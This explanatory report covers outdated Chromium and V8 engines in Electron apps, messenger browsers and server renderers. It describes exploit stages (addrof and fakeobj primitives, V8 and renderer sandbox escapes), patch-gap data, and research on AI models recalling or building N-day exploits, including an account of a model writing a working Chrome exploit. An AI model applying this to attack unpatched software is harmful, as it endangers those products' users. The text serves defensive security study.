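# Outdated Chromium in Electron apps and other products: do recalled V8 exploits still pose a real risk?

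## What is a Chromium embedder, and what does an exploit for its JavaScript engine consist of?

Chromium is the open-source browser project that Google builds Chrome from. Its code is also in many products that few people would call browsers, such as chat programs, code editors, the windows that open links inside messaging apps, and servers that turn web pages into images. A product that ships its own copy of Chromium, or just of its JavaScript engine, V8, is an embedder. V8 runs the JavaScript in web pages, as well as WebAssembly, a compact low-level code format for programs that need speed. Embedding is an intended use of V8, since its *Documentation* is written for C++ developers who want to include the engine in their own applications.

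Chrome gets a release with security fixes every week, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ*. Because security bugs in V8 are so frequent, the FAQ advises makers of other products that use the engine to take a new version every week, without trying to judge which fixes matter. Many embedders update less often, so their users run an engine with flaws that Google has already publicly fixed. For some of those flaws, a working exploit (a program that lets an attacker take advantage of the flaw) is also public.

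### Three embedders

The chat program Discord runs on Electron, a framework for writing desktop applications in web languages. Electron embeds both Chromium and Node.js in the application's binary, according to its maintainers' *What is Electron?*. Node.js gives JavaScript access to the operating system, which a web page normally lacks. *ElectroVolt*, a 2022 conference talk by Krishna, Garrett and colleagues, lists Visual Studio Code, Teams, Discord and Slack as Electron applications, along with more than 500 others. Someone who installs four of these programs has four extra copies of Chromium, and each changes only when that program's maker ships an update. Electron's maintainers consider the bundling a strength because an application can ship with the latest Chromium and run the same way on every desktop system, but the application's maker has to keep that copy up to date. In April 2026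 Discord's copy was nine major versions behind Chrome, according to *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) by the security company Hacktron.

A browser built into a messaging app is less visible. Android offers apps a standard component for showing web pages, but WeChat used its own. In 2024, researchers at the security group Cisco Talos examined WeChat's component and found a version of V8 from October 2020 (*Vulnerability in Tencent WeChat custom browser could lead to remote code execution*). WeChat downloads this component separately from the app, after the user first logs in, so an up-to-date app can still contain an old browser. Tapping a link in a chat was enough to load a stranger's JavaScript into it. An app's own browser component isn't necessarily outdated, though. Facebook's Android app also includes its own Chromium-based engine, and Meta's *Launching a new Chromium-based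 WebView for Android* (2022) lists better security among the reasons.

The third kind of embedder runs without a user in front of it. One example is PostHog, which sells software for analysing how people use websites. To make heatmaps of web pages, its servers opened the pages in Chromium and took screenshots. In May 2026 a security researcher got into PostHog's production systems through a known vulnerability in its outdated copy of Chromium, according to the company's *Security advisories*.

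An old engine matters in all three places because it runs code from strangers. The messenger and the server do this by design. In a desktop chat program, the attacker usually has to find a way to run their code first, such as a flaw in how the program displays an embedded video.

### Why compiling on the fly invites memory errors

V8 starts by interpreting JavaScript source code step by step, which is slow. While the program is running, it translates the functions that run most often into machine code, which is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. To produce fast code, the compiler relies on what it has observed so far, for example that a variable has always held a small whole number, and removes checks that therefore look redundant. One such check compares a position in an array with the array's length, to stop the program from reading past the end. If the compiler doesn't account for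 one way the array can shrink between an early check and a later use, it removes the later check, and the machine code reads or writes memory that belongs to something else.

Samuel Groß, who works on V8 security at Google, explains in *JS Engine Security in 2025* (2025) that in an ordinary application the attacker controls only the data, and the compiler can guarantee memory safety. In a JavaScript engine, the attacker supplies the code and attacks the compiler itself. V8's developers therefore argue in *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) that rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not remove these bugs, because a compiler with no memory errors in its own code can still make a logic mistake and generate machine code that has them.

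Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* (2025) estimates that turning off V8's optimising compilers would have stopped about half of the V8 bugs that attackers are known to have exploited. The other half are in parts of the engine such as the interpreter, the parser and the garbage collector (which reclaims unused memory). Groß adds that halving the bugs does not halve the exploits, presumably because an attacker needs only one that works, and he estimates that turning the compilers off reduces speed by 5 to 90 percent. Browsers therefore keep their compilers on, and V8 remains a common target. V8's developers report that every Chrome exploit defenders caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that 60 percent of those flaws were in V8.

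Many of these bugs are type confusions. Numbers and the addresses of objects are both stored in memory as patterns of bits, so the engine has to keep track of which is which. A type confusion occurs when the engine handles one kind of data as another. The security company Calif describes one in Safari, Apple's browser, where the compiler treated a list of object addresses as a list of plain numbers. Groß describes one in V8, where some code treated any object in a certain broad family as an ordinary JavaScript object unless it was a proxy, a special wrapper type. This was correct when the code was written, but around 2023 WebAssembly gained its own objects in the same family, and the code wrongly treated them as ordinary JavaScript objects too. The WeChat flaw was also a type confusion, as was a V8 bug listed in February 2026 by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

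### The stages of an exploit

An attacker needs several more steps to get from a bug of this kind to control of a computer. *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a conference talk by Groß (2024), shows the usual sequence: a V8 bug, corrupted memory, the ability to read and write memory at will, code running inside the browser's restricted process, and finally code running outside it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test of how far AI models get with known V8 bugs, divides most of this sequence into 16 abilities that a program can check one by one.

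The first stage, triggering the bug, is entirely specific to that bug. The attacker writes JavaScript or WebAssembly that reaches the faulty code and makes it misbehave. Lee and Brumley count reaching the code and provoking a fault separately, and they test for the fault by running the same file on the vulnerable and repaired engines and comparing the results. Often the only visible effect is a crash. Bugs in the JIT compilers rarely cause a crash at this stage, because the compiler has emitted wrong code but nothing has yet touched the wrong memory.

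Next, the attacker turns the fault into a dependable, reusable ability, which security researchers call a primitive. Two primitives are common in attacks on JavaScript engines. Addrof (short for "address of") reveals where an object is in memory, which JavaScript normally hides. Fakeobj does the reverse by making the engine treat data the attacker chose as an object. With both, the attacker can forge objects whose contents the engine will act on.

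The attacker then uses forged objects to read and write memory freely, at first only within V8's heap, where the engine keeps JavaScript objects. In older engines, going further took little extra work, because objects on the heap held the raw addresses of data elsewhere, and an attacker who altered one of those addresses could reach any memory in the process. The V8 sandbox is designed to block that step. It confines the heap to a reserved region, typically one terabyte of address space, and replaces the raw addresses with offsets that cannot point outside the region or with entries in a table that the attacker cannot rewrite. Lee and Brumley therefore call this confined access "caged" reading and writing.

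An attacker generally needs a second flaw to escape the V8 sandbox. According to V8's developers, nearly all such flaws found by early 2024 were simple, such as code outside the sandbox that relied on a number stored inside it without checking it. Groß said in 2025 that attackers now need several bugs "or one really good one". His example of the latter was a single V8 flaw, discovered by Google's AI bug-finder Big Sleep, that also got past the sandbox. Once outside the sandbox, the attacker can read and write the memory of the whole process. The attacker must also learn where the program's own code is, because operating systems randomize its location.

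The attacker then runs code by diverting the processor from the program's normal path to instructions he has chosen. Lee and Brumley again record two abilities here, controlling where the processor goes next and executing the attacker's code. On one bug, a model they tested gained that control but did not execute the code.

Even then, an attacker in Chrome is confined to the renderer, the process that handles web content. The operating system grants this process very few rights, and these restrictions form the renderer sandbox. It is separate from the V8 sandbox, which confines damaged memory within a process. The official description of a V8 flaw that attackers were already exploiting in June 2026 reflects this distinction. The flaw let them run code "inside a sandbox", according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11645 (GCVE-0-2026-11645)* (2026). Reaching the user's files from there takes a further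 exploit, against the browser's main process or the operating system. A series of exploits that each get past one barrier is called an exploit chain. PostHog ran its Chromium without the renderer sandbox, so an attacker there would need one fewer exploit.

The top rung of Lee and Brumley's ladder is running code in a standalone build of V8. A model that reaches it has not taken over anyone's computer. The two researchers acknowledge this, and they do not grade whether an exploit would work when the attacker is unsure of the exact version, or whether it does anything useful once it runs.

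### Why the middle stages look alike

Bugs differ widely, but attackers want the same capabilities from them. Once an exploit has the addrof and fakeobj primitives, the rest of its code doesn't depend on which bug supplied them. Anyone who has written or read that later code can reuse it with the next bug.

Accounts of exploits published between 2018 and 2026 describe the same two primitives, addrof and fakeobj. RET2 Systems (2018), a security firm, described a Safari exploit in six phases that run in nearly the same order as the stages above, and called the two primitives "generic", although Safari has a different engine from Chrome. In *3 Years of Attacking JavaScript Engines*, Groß, writing as saelo (2019), found them "still alive and kicking" with only minor changes. The second part of a series by Groß (2020) on another Safari exploit starts with the "well-known" pair already obtained.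 The Safari attack chain that Calif described in 2026 also builds both.

Defenders also treat these stages as standard. V8's *V8 Sandbox - Readme* describes a test interface that emulates "common exploit primitives" so that people can probe the sandbox without first finding a bug in the engine. Liam D. (2026), in *V8 Heap Archaeology*, proposes searching a browser's memory for the traces these primitives leave, even when the attacker's bug is unknown. This can work only if different exploits leave similar traces.

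The reuse has limits. Saelo's notes also list techniques that had stopped working in Safari by 2019, after Apple's engineers randomised identifiers that forged objects depended on and isolated the buffers that attackers often abused. The V8 sandbox later had a comparable effect in Chrome. The pair of primitives and the order of the stages have lasted, but the steps after them have had to change as defences arrived. An embedder with an old engine lacks some of these defences. Chrome had the V8 sandbox on by default only from about 2022, so the older recipe, which doesn't include escaping that sandbox, still applies to a V8 from 2020.

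This repetition matters because language models are likely to retain text that recurs in many public write-ups. Lee and Brumley saw signs of this in the models they tested, which relied more on what they call "technique-level recall", meaning familiar bug patterns and ways of building primitives, than on copying any one published exploit word for word.

### Known bugs, recall and uplift

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed upstream, but that some software in use still contains. N-days take less work to exploit than zero-days. Chromium's security team warns that a flaw becomes easier to exploit once its fix is out. The fix shows where the mistake was, and many V8 fixes come with a test that triggers it, as Lee and Brumley note.

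This advantage lasts for a period called the patch gap. Amy Ressler of the Chrome security team, quoted by the security firm Duo in 2023, used the term for the time between a fix landing in Chromium's code and its release in a stable version of Chrome. The gap is longer for an embedder, as Krishna and colleagues point out, because the fix has to pass from Chrome to Electron, for example, and then from Electron to the application. It ends only when the fixed engine reaches the product's users.

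A model might help an attacker inside that gap in several ways, which require very different abilities. Recipe recall means reproducing a known exploit, or a standard construction such as addrof, from training data or public pages without solving any new problem. Porting means changing a working exploit so that it runs on another version, processor or operating system. In *Breaking into PostHog* (2026), the researcher Harsh Jaiswal describes an exploit that would have needed porting. A colleague had written it using a bug that was also present in PostHog's version of Chromium, but it worked only on ARM processors, and Jaiswal expected PostHog's servers to have Intel-type ones, so he picked a different bug. Adaptation goes further than porting because the model has to find another way forward when the known recipe fails.

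Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it. The comparison matters because an attacker without a model can still use a search engine, and anything the model memorised from a public page may still be there.

"Patch gaps used to be survivable because exploits were hard," Jaiswal writes. Recall removes only some of that difficulty. A published exploit still has to fit the target build, and the steps for getting past newer barriers are less standard than the primitives. But an old engine may lack those barriers, its bugs have names and public fixes, and the middle steps of the exploit have been in print for years. If such engines remain in use, it is unclear whether a model needs more than recall to be dangerous.

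## How far behind Chrome do embedders run, and why?

In April 2026, a researcher at Hacktron checked the Chromium version in five desktop apps on one computer and found that they were between one and 15 major versions behind Chrome. A V8 bug from that spring shows where a fix can be delayed before it reaches apps like these.

### The path of one fix

The bug, CVE-2026-5873, lets a web page read and write memory it should not be able to access. Google received the report on 25 March 2026 and fixed the bug in Chrome 147. Chrome had a new major version every four weeks at the time, which puts version 147 in early April, so Chrome's users could install the fix about two weeks after the report.

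Users of Electron apps had to wait for Electron first. Its maintainers built only on even-numbered versions of Chromium, so they skipped 147 and released Electron 42, with Chromium 148, in May. Until then, they could backport the fix, or copy it into older versions of Electron. They do this only for the three newest major versions, which in April were 39, 40 and 41, according to Electron (2026). Discord used Chromium 138, which came with Electron 37, and support for that version had ended in January. To get the fix, Discord had to move to a newer major version of Electron or backport the fix itself.

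The final step, applying the update, is up to the user. An exploit for this bug worked on the Hacktron researcher's everyday copy of Chrome because the researcher had not yet clicked the update button.

### From public code to Chrome's users

Fixes typically take weeks to get from Chromium's public code to the stable channel, the version most people use, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). This is because Chromium's developers put nearly every change into the main copy of the code first. At regular intervals they split off a branch, test it for a few weeks and release it as the next major version. They can also copy a fix straight into an existing branch, but this takes time and can introduce new faults. Release managers therefore review each request under Chromium's *Merge Request Process*, which lists security patches among the accepted reasons.

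Under Chrome's old schedule, developers created a branch every four weeks and released it 29 days later, so a fix that just missed one branch, and that nobody copied to it, took about eight weeks to reach users. Chrome 153 began a two-week cycle on 8 September 2026, with 22 days between branch and release, which cuts the longest wait to about five weeks. Both waits are calculated from dates in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026).

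Fixes for serious bugs take a shorter route. Google copies them into the current stable branch and ships them in weekly security updates. In July 2026 it was testing two updates a week. In the same post, Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days in total. That figure is hard to reconcile with "weeks" unless it covers only the fixes that take the shorter route.

A release also doesn't reach everyone on the same day. Google (2026) first gave Chrome 153 for Android to a small percentage of users, with the full release scheduled for 13 days later. Chrome then downloads an update in the background but applies it only when the browser restarts. Google considers this wait a significant part of the risk from N-days, since people have good reasons to put off restarting.

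Embedders that cannot adopt a new version every two weeks can use Google's official alternative, the Extended Stable channel. Google maintains each major version there for eight weeks and adds security fixes weekly. It tries to backport every fix rated critical, high or medium, but according to Google's *Extended Stable channel*, complex changes or large features that improve security may reach only the ordinary stable channel. An embedder on Extended Stable can be three major versions behind and still have most of the fixes. Even so, the ordinary channel is the safest choice for embedders too, according to *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026).

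### Electron's eight weeks

Electron's maintainers modify Chromium to suit their framework and have to redo some of this work for each new version. *Lost in Translation* (Paloscia, Solomos et al., 2025), a study of how Electron differs from Chrome, gives this as the reason Electron releases less often than Chrome. Electron has released a new major version every eight weeks since September 2021. When the maintainers chose that interval, Chrome was about to move to four weeks, so Electron could follow every second version. They also cited Chrome's new Extended Stable channel and a Microsoft Store rule that Chromium-based apps stay within two major versions of the latest.

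Chrome has shortened its release interval again, from four weeks to two, but Electron has not changed its own. Electron 44 contains Chromium 152 and Electron 45 contains Chromium 156, according to Electron's release announcements, so Electron now skips three of every four Chromium versions.

As a result, even a well-maintained Electron app can have an old Chromium version number. In mid-November 2026, when Chrome had reached version 157 by its published schedule, the three supported versions of Electron contained Chromium 156, 152 and 150. An app could be seven major versions behind Chrome and still be on a version of Electron that was getting fixes. Under Electron's support policy, the newest of the three gets every fix, the middle one gets most of them, and the oldest gets only security fixes.

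All three had new releases between 12 and 14 November, so Electron does not seem to cause most of the delay. The community site endoflife.date estimates that Electron usually adopts a new stable Chromium within one or two weeks, though this isn't guaranteed. The longer delays occur when app makers do not adopt a fixed version of Electron after it becomes available.

### Why app makers fall behind

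Electron supports three major versions at a time and releases a new one every eight weeks, so each version gets fixes for about 24 weeks. An app maker therefore has to make a major upgrade roughly every five and a half months. It also has to make minor upgrades, because the maintainers put fixes only into the latest minor release. An app on version 42.0, for example, has to move to 42.1 to get a fix released in that version.

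A major Electron upgrade can break a working app. Electron 44 changed how programs read and write the clipboard, so any app that used the old functions needs new code. It also dropped support for macOS 12 and 32-bit Windows. A company with customers on 32-bit Windows can stay on Electron 43 until January 2027, when support for that version ends. After that, it has to choose between supporting those customers and getting security fixes. Electron's maintainers previously delayed a similar choice for companies with customers on Windows 7 and 8 by extending support for Electron 22 until October 2023.

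New versions also have bugs. After publishing Electron 41.0.0, the maintainers fixed several high-priority bugs and recommended that developers start with 41.0.2. An app maker who waits a few weeks before upgrading avoids such bugs but keeps the old engine in the app during that time.

Upgrading can also threaten a security feature. *Rise of Inspectron* (Ali, Ghasemisharif and colleagues, 2024) examined 109 Electron apps with a tool that looks for insecure settings. In 11 of the apps, the code that controlled which new windows could open relied on a mechanism that Electron had marked for removal. When their developers upgrade, they have to rewrite that code or lose the protection. Developers who no longer work on an app full time may prefer not to upgrade.

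Once the new version of the app is ready, its maker has to test and release it, and each company does so on its own timetable. Then the user has to restart the program. Many people leave a chat program open for days, and it uses the old engine until they close it.

### What the measurements found

Ali and colleagues carried out the largest of the available surveys. They looked through 282 entries in the showcase of apps on Electron's website, left out apps that cost money, had disappeared or didn't run on Linux or macOS, and downloaded the remaining 167. In May 2023 they started each app in a mode that reports the versions of its components.

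Some of the apps contained a four-year-old release of Electron, but most contained one between six months and two years old. These ages are stronger evidence than a Chromium version number because they refer to the exact Electron release in each app. A release from November 2022 cannot contain a fix written in February 2023, even if Electron's maintainers added that fix to later releases in the same series. An app could still have the fix if its maker built its own copy of Electron and added it.

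The showcase includes old and little-used programs, and each counts as much as Slack, so the survey doesn't show how many people were using an outdated engine. Ali and colleagues partly made up for this by collecting past versions of eight popular apps, from August 2020 to May 2023, and all eight were consistently behind Chrome. When they looked more closely at three apps in May 2023, they found engines 13, 22 and 24 major versions behind.

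Paloscia and colleagues picked 30 apps at random from the same showcase and examined how they were set up, but did not measure the age of their engines. They also compared eight versions of Electron, from March 2021 to July 2024, with the matching versions of Chromium and found eight weaknesses in how Electron applies the web's security rules. One, in the handling of cookies, was limited to the oldest of these versions. The other seven were in every version tested, so apps that kept up with Electron would still have had them. Electron's maintainers told the researchers that the behaviour was intended.

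Hacktron's snapshot is much smaller but more recent. Chrome was at version 147 when the researcher took it.

| App, April 2026 | Chromium version | Major versions behind Chrome | Electron version | Supported by Electron at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 146 | 1 | 41 | Yes |
| Notion | 144 | 3 | 40 | Yes |
| Cursor | 142 | 5 | 39 | Yes |
| Discord | 138 | 9 | 37 | No |
| Slack | 132 | 15 | 34 | No |

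The last two columns follow from the fixed pairing of Electron and Chromium versions, and they split the five apps by whether their Electron version still received security fixes. Claude Desktop was one version behind because no newer stable Electron existed. Notion and Cursor were on older versions that still received fixes, although their makers may not have installed the latest ones. Discord and Slack were on versions that Electron's maintainers no longer patched, so their lag is much more likely to mean open vulnerabilities.

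The five apps show that a lag like the one Ali and colleagues found in 2023 still existed three years later in products from large companies. However, they happened to be on one researcher's computer, so they are not a representative sample of all embedders.

All of these figures come from desktop apps. None of the three studies covers televisions, cars, servers or the browsers inside phone apps, which may lag by different amounts. WeChat, the messenger described earlier, had a V8 more than three years old when Cisco Talos examined it, which is worse than anything in Hacktron's table.

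### What a version number leaves out

People usually express the lag in major versions because that number is easy to look up, but it has become harder to interpret in 2026. In April, nine versions behind meant at least 36 weeks of Chrome releases, whereas nine versions take 18 weeks on the two-week cycle. Anyone who repeats Hacktron's count next year could therefore find larger numbers in apps whose makers update as often as before.

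Each version also contains far more security fixes than it used to. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150 together, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, mostly because it now uses AI models to find bugs and draft fixes. That is an average of 536 per version, up from fewer than 47, so an embedder that skips one version today may miss more fixes than one that skipped ten in 2024. The count covers the whole browser, not just V8, and a published fix does not mean anyone has written an exploit.

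Backporting, by contrast, can make an app look more outdated than it is. Electron 43 first came out with Chromium 150.0.7871.46, and by November it contained 150.0.7871.250. Someone who reads only the "150" would miss more than four months of fixes. Even the full number can omit fixes, because Electron can take them from newer Chromium and V8 code without changing the Chromium version number. According to Softpedia's *Electron Changelog*, a November 2026 release of Electron 45 included a separate set of such fixes alongside a Chromium update.

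An old engine can also predate a bug. Chromium's security team tracks when bugs entered the code. Chromium's *Security Release Management* gives the example of a bug labeled "M122", which appeared after the stable release of version 121, so the older branch needs no fix. Hacktron got an exploit for CVE-2026-5873 to work on a Chromium 138 build, so that bug is at least as old as version 138, but this doesn't show whether it was already in 132, the version in Slack. An older engine lacks more of the recent bugs, but it keeps every bug from its own time that nobody has fixed.

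Finally, an attacker may be unable to reach the vulnerable code. Ali and colleagues tried a public demonstration of CVE-2022-3656, a file-access bug, on WhatsApp's desktop app. The demonstration depends on the user dragging a file into the window, and WhatsApp's own code for handling dragged files interfered with it. The app's copy of Chromium still contained the flaw.

Most apps in their survey were less restrictive. Only 24 of the 109 limited which pages could load in the app's main window, and only 32 stopped arbitrary pages from opening in new windows. In the others, a link could open an untrusted page and run its JavaScript in the old engine. The real numbers of apps with these restrictions may be somewhat higher, because the researchers opened each app without using it and could have missed restrictions that take effect later.

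### Does this build contain this bug?

One case in the same study shows how to settle the question for a single build. CVE-2021-30632 is a V8 bug that lets an attacker write outside the intended memory. Google fixed it in Chrome 93, in September 2021. In May 2023, the current desktop apps for WordPress.com, WhatsApp and Postman (a tool for software developers) used Chromium 89, 91 and 100. By version number alone, the first two should have had the bug and Postman should not.

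Ali and colleagues then ran the public demonstration of the bug in each app's developer console, a window for entering JavaScript by hand, to see whether it corrupted memory. It worked in the WordPress.com app. It failed in Postman, as expected, but also in WhatsApp.

The demonstration might have failed on WhatsApp for three reasons. First, the bug might have entered V8 after version 91, but this is very unlikely because the WordPress.com result shows it was already there in version 89. Second, Electron's maintainers might have backported the fix without changing the Chromium version number. To check this, an investigator can find the exact Electron release inside the app, see whether it came out after September 2021, and look for the fix in its release notes or source code. If the fix isn't there, the remaining explanation is that the demonstration doesn't work on this build. Exploit code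 often depends on small details of the engine, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the bug is absent. Running the demonstration on two builds of the engine that differ only in the fix would show whether it can detect the bug at all.

A second V8 bug, CVE-2022-1364, gave a different result on the same three apps. Its demonstration worked in WordPress.com and WhatsApp and failed only in Postman. Google fixed the bug in Chrome 100.0.4896.127, and Postman had 100.0.4896.160. Builds of version 100 from before the fix still had the flaw, so the full version number matters. For WhatsApp, the second test made the puzzle over the first bug less important, since the app's engine had a publicly known V8 flaw either way.

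Both tests ran in the developer console, so they show whether the engine was vulnerable but not whether an outsider could exploit it. Of the two vulnerable apps, WordPress.com's opened links from blog comments in its own window, so an attacker could post a link in a comment and wait for the blog's owner to click it. WhatsApp's didn't let users open outside websites except facebook.com, so an attacker would first have needed another way in, such as a flaw on Facebook's site.

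## Which barriers remain in an old embedded build?

In May 2023, the WordPress.com desktop app ran on an old version of Electron and had no renderer sandbox, so an exploit for the V8 bug CVE-2021-30632 could have given an attacker control of the computer. In a copy of Chrome with the same engine, the attacker would have controlled only the renderer and would have needed another exploit to reach the user's files.

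A product that embeds Chromium can lack one of Chrome's barriers because its copy of Chromium is too old to include it or because the product's developers switched it off. Barriers that are present may still have publicly known vulnerabilities.

### The V8 sandbox

According to Electron (2022), Google turned on the V8 sandbox, or "memory cage", in Chrome 103, and Electron's maintainers did the same in Electron 21. Apps on Electron 20 or earlier don't have it, so a single heap bug can be enough to give an attacker access to all of the process's memory.

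For about two years, V8's sandbox was enabled but unfinished. Its developers turned it on early mainly to check its stability and measure its effect on speed, and they described Chrome 123, in spring 2024, as a sort of "beta" release. In his talk that year, Groß said that parts of the engine, such as the interpreter's bytecode and the data that describes compiled code, had to move out of the sandboxed region because an attacker who altered them there could escape. He noted that some of this work remained. An engine from 2022 or 2023 may therefore have a weaker sandbox than a current one, even though both have it enabled.

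Researchers have found holes in later versions too. Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, tested the sandbox assuming that an attacker already controls everything inside it. Their tool could change any value that trusted code outside the sandbox read from inside, and they then looked for memory errors outside. They found 19 security bugs this way and reported them to Google, which withholds details for up to 90 days and then publishes them. An attacker targeting a year-old build can therefore read about escapes that Google has since fixed.

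Some current builds also lack the V8 sandbox. According to V8's readme, the sandbox reserves so much address space that it works only in 64-bit builds. Customers on 32-bit Windows therefore don't have this barrier, even in apps built on Electron 43, which is still supported.

According to V8's documentation, the sandbox also depends on pointer compression, which stores memory addresses in half the usual space. Node.js leaves pointer compression off by default, as Platformatic's *We cut Node.js' Memory in half* explains. Bars and colleagues include programs built on Node.js among those the sandbox protects, but it cannot protect programs that use a standard Node.js build.

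Electron uses pointer compression, which limits V8's heap to four gigabytes. For apps that need more, Electron suggests bundling a separate copy of Node.js or compiling a custom version of Electron with compression turned off. With either workaround, some of the app's JavaScript runs without the V8 sandbox. One maintainer explained on GitHub that they had considered publishing official builds without the sandbox but decided against it because of the cost. A company that wants such a build has to maintain it itself, which adds work to each upgrade.

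### The renderer sandbox

Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that look for bugs in the browser, describes the sandboxing outside the engine. Every Chromium process except the main browser process has a sandbox. The renderer's is among the strictest, while the graphics and networking processes have weaker ones. In an Electron app, a sandboxed process can use processor time and memory, but it must go through a more privileged process for anything else, such as writing to the disk or opening a window.

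To escape a renderer, an attacker needs a bug in one of Chromium's privileged processes or in the operating system. An update from Microsoft or Apple fixes an operating-system bug for every program on the computer, however old, but a bug in Chromium's processes remains in the app until its maker ships a fixed version.

Electron has turned the renderer sandbox on by default since version 20, released in August 2022. Ali and colleagues examined 109 apps in 2023 and found that 64 ran without the sandbox, which they attribute largely to the use of older Electron versions. Developers can also turn the sandbox off for a single window. Enabling Node integration, which gives a page access to Node.js, turns it off automatically, according to Electron's *Process Sandboxing*.

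A newer version of Electron doesn't guarantee that an app uses the renderer sandbox. Discord was on Electron 37 in April 2026, 17 major versions after the sandbox became the default, yet Hacktron's researcher found that its main window ran without one. Discord's developers must have overridden the default. The other four apps on the researcher's computer had the sandbox on, including Slack, which had the oldest engine of the five.

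### Node integration and context isolation

Two Electron settings determine how much an attacker can do with ordinary JavaScript, without exploiting an engine bug. With Node integration on, a script in a page can start programs on the computer. Electron has had this setting off by default since version 5, but the developers had turned it on in 49 of the 109 apps. An attacker who manages to run a script in such an app doesn't need a V8 exploit, so a newer engine would not stop the attack. Krishna and colleagues ran commands through Visual Studio Code this way, using a flaw in how it displayed formatted text.

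Context isolation separates a page from the "preload" script that Electron apps often load alongside it. This small script can use privileged functions and passes a selection of them on to the page. Without isolation, the two share JavaScript's built-in objects, such as arrays, and a hostile page can redefine these to make the script expose its privileges. Context isolation gives each side its own copies. It became the default in Electron 12, but 54 of the 109 apps did not have it.

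Context isolation protects against hostile scripts, but Krishna and colleagues showed in 2022 that a V8 exploit could turn it off. Electron kept the setting in the renderer's own memory, where the exploit could overwrite it. Apps built on an old enough version of Electron can still contain this flaw, CVE-2022-29247.

In one unnamed app, the researchers used this method to send a message to the main process, which then opened a program on the computer. The app's renderer sandbox was on, but they did not have to break it because the main process carried out the request.

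Electron apps rely on such messages for ordinary tasks like saving files, so a carelessly written message handler can give an attacker the same result as a sandbox escape. Ali and colleagues found custom message channels in 43 apps, and only 13 of these checked who had sent a message. Updating Chromium would not fix the other 30, because the mistake is in the apps' own code.

### Operating-system defences

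Windows, macOS and Linux load programs at unpredictable addresses and can stop the processor from running ordinary data as code. These defences still protect an outdated app on an up-to-date computer, but much less once an attacker can read and write all of the process's memory. The attacker can then look up the addresses they need and reuse code that is already there. According to V8's developers, the usual next step is to change a stored function address or chain together fragments of existing code.

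They also expect little from memory tagging, a processor feature that labels regions of memory and blocks access through an address with the wrong label. JavaScript code can discover the labels by measuring side effects in the processor, and V8 would have to give its entire heap the same label.

Other defences are part of the program itself, so updating the operating system doesn't add them. Chrome's developers have hardened the browser's C++ library, for example by adding checks that positions in lists are within range. V8's developers give an example of a V8 sandbox escape that these checks would stop. A build from before the hardening lacks the checks and may also contain bugs that they would have caught.

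### Two bugs or three

Hacktron's researcher estimated that an attacker needs three bugs to take over an app with the renderer sandbox on: one to corrupt V8's heap, one to escape the V8 sandbox and one to escape the renderer sandbox. Groß lists the same three requirements in *Sandboxing V8*. An attack on Discord's main window needed only two, because an attacker who got past the V8 sandbox could already run programs with the user's rights.

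The count changes with the barriers in each product:

| Barriers in place | Browser bugs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Node integration on | 0 | Visual Studio Code, 2021 flaw |
| Neither sandbox | 1 | Discord with Chromium 83 |
| V8 sandbox only | 2 | Discord in April 2026 |
| Both sandboxes | 3 | The other four apps Hacktron checked |

The two Discord rows show how an upgrade can help even when the app's Chromium is still out of date. Krishna and colleagues used one V8 exploit to attack the older version in a window without the renderer sandbox. By April 2026, Discord's engine included the V8 sandbox, so the attack needed one more bug.

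The table gives the number of bugs an attack usually needs, but a particular attack may need fewer. An unusually powerful V8 bug can get past the V8 sandbox by itself, and a carelessly written message handler can make a renderer sandbox escape unnecessary.

Chromium's engine, the engine's sandbox and the privileged processes come in one package, so an embedder that misses the fixes for one usually misses the fixes for the others. Needing three bugs therefore doesn't make an attack on an old build three times as hard. Discord's Chromium was at least 36 weeks behind in April 2026, much longer than the 90 days for which Google may withhold details of a bug. Hacktron's researcher took the V8 sandbox escape from Chromium's public bug tracker and reports that all five apps also had publicly known, unpatched flaws that could let an attacker escape the renderer sandbox.

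An attacker who targets Chrome with new bugs has to find each one first. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five vulnerabilities that took three months of part-time work with AI tools in 2026. The chain led from V8 to the graphics process, whose sandbox is weaker than the renderer's but still restricts it. Calif also reports that the defences around that process were harder to defeat on Linux than on Windows.

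Hacktron's two-bug count has stronger evidence behind it than its three-bug count. The researcher's two-bug exploit worked, although in a test build of Chrome 138 with the renderer sandbox turned off rather than in Discord itself. The three-bug count remained an estimate because the researcher considered that version possible in theory but gave up on guiding the AI model through it. It also requires all three bugs to be present in the same build.

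### Getting hostile code into the app

None of these counts includes the flaw an attacker may need to get JavaScript into the product. People regularly open unfamiliar websites in a browser, so an attacker only has to set up a page and attract visitors. A desktop chat app mostly loads pages from its own vendor. To use Hacktron's exploit against Discord, an attacker would also have needed a script-injection flaw on discord.com, which lets an outsider's text run as code in the site's pages. The researcher left open how hard it would be to find one.

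In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found another way into Discord by injecting a script into one of the video players it embedded in chats. The player ran in a restricted frame, but a mistake in how Discord handled new windows let them open their own page in a window without the renderer sandbox. They ran the V8 exploit there. The attack needed only one browser bug, but also two other flaws to reach the unsandboxed window.

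The researchers achieved code execution in 20 Electron apps in total. This is good evidence that determined researchers can find entry points, but the talk doesn't include the number of failed attempts, so it doesn't show what share of apps they could have broken into.

A content security policy is a standard defence against injected scripts. It lists the sources from which a page may load code. Ali and colleagues found such policies in only 18 of the 109 apps, and Google's checking tool gave warnings about 16 of them.

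Links can also bring in hostile code if the app opens them in its own window. As the previous section described, most of the apps in the survey did not prevent this. The outside page may then get more access than it would in a browser, because it can use the functions the preload script exposes to the vendor's page.

Even an app that sends most links to the browser may make exceptions. In 2023, Notion opened most links in the browser but allowed the login pages of its customers' companies to open inside the app. Ali and colleagues found that these pages could send messages to Notion's main process and read the tokens that identified the user to Notion's servers. An attacker would first have had to compromise a company's login page, and would then have gained access to the company's Notion workspace rather than control of the computer.

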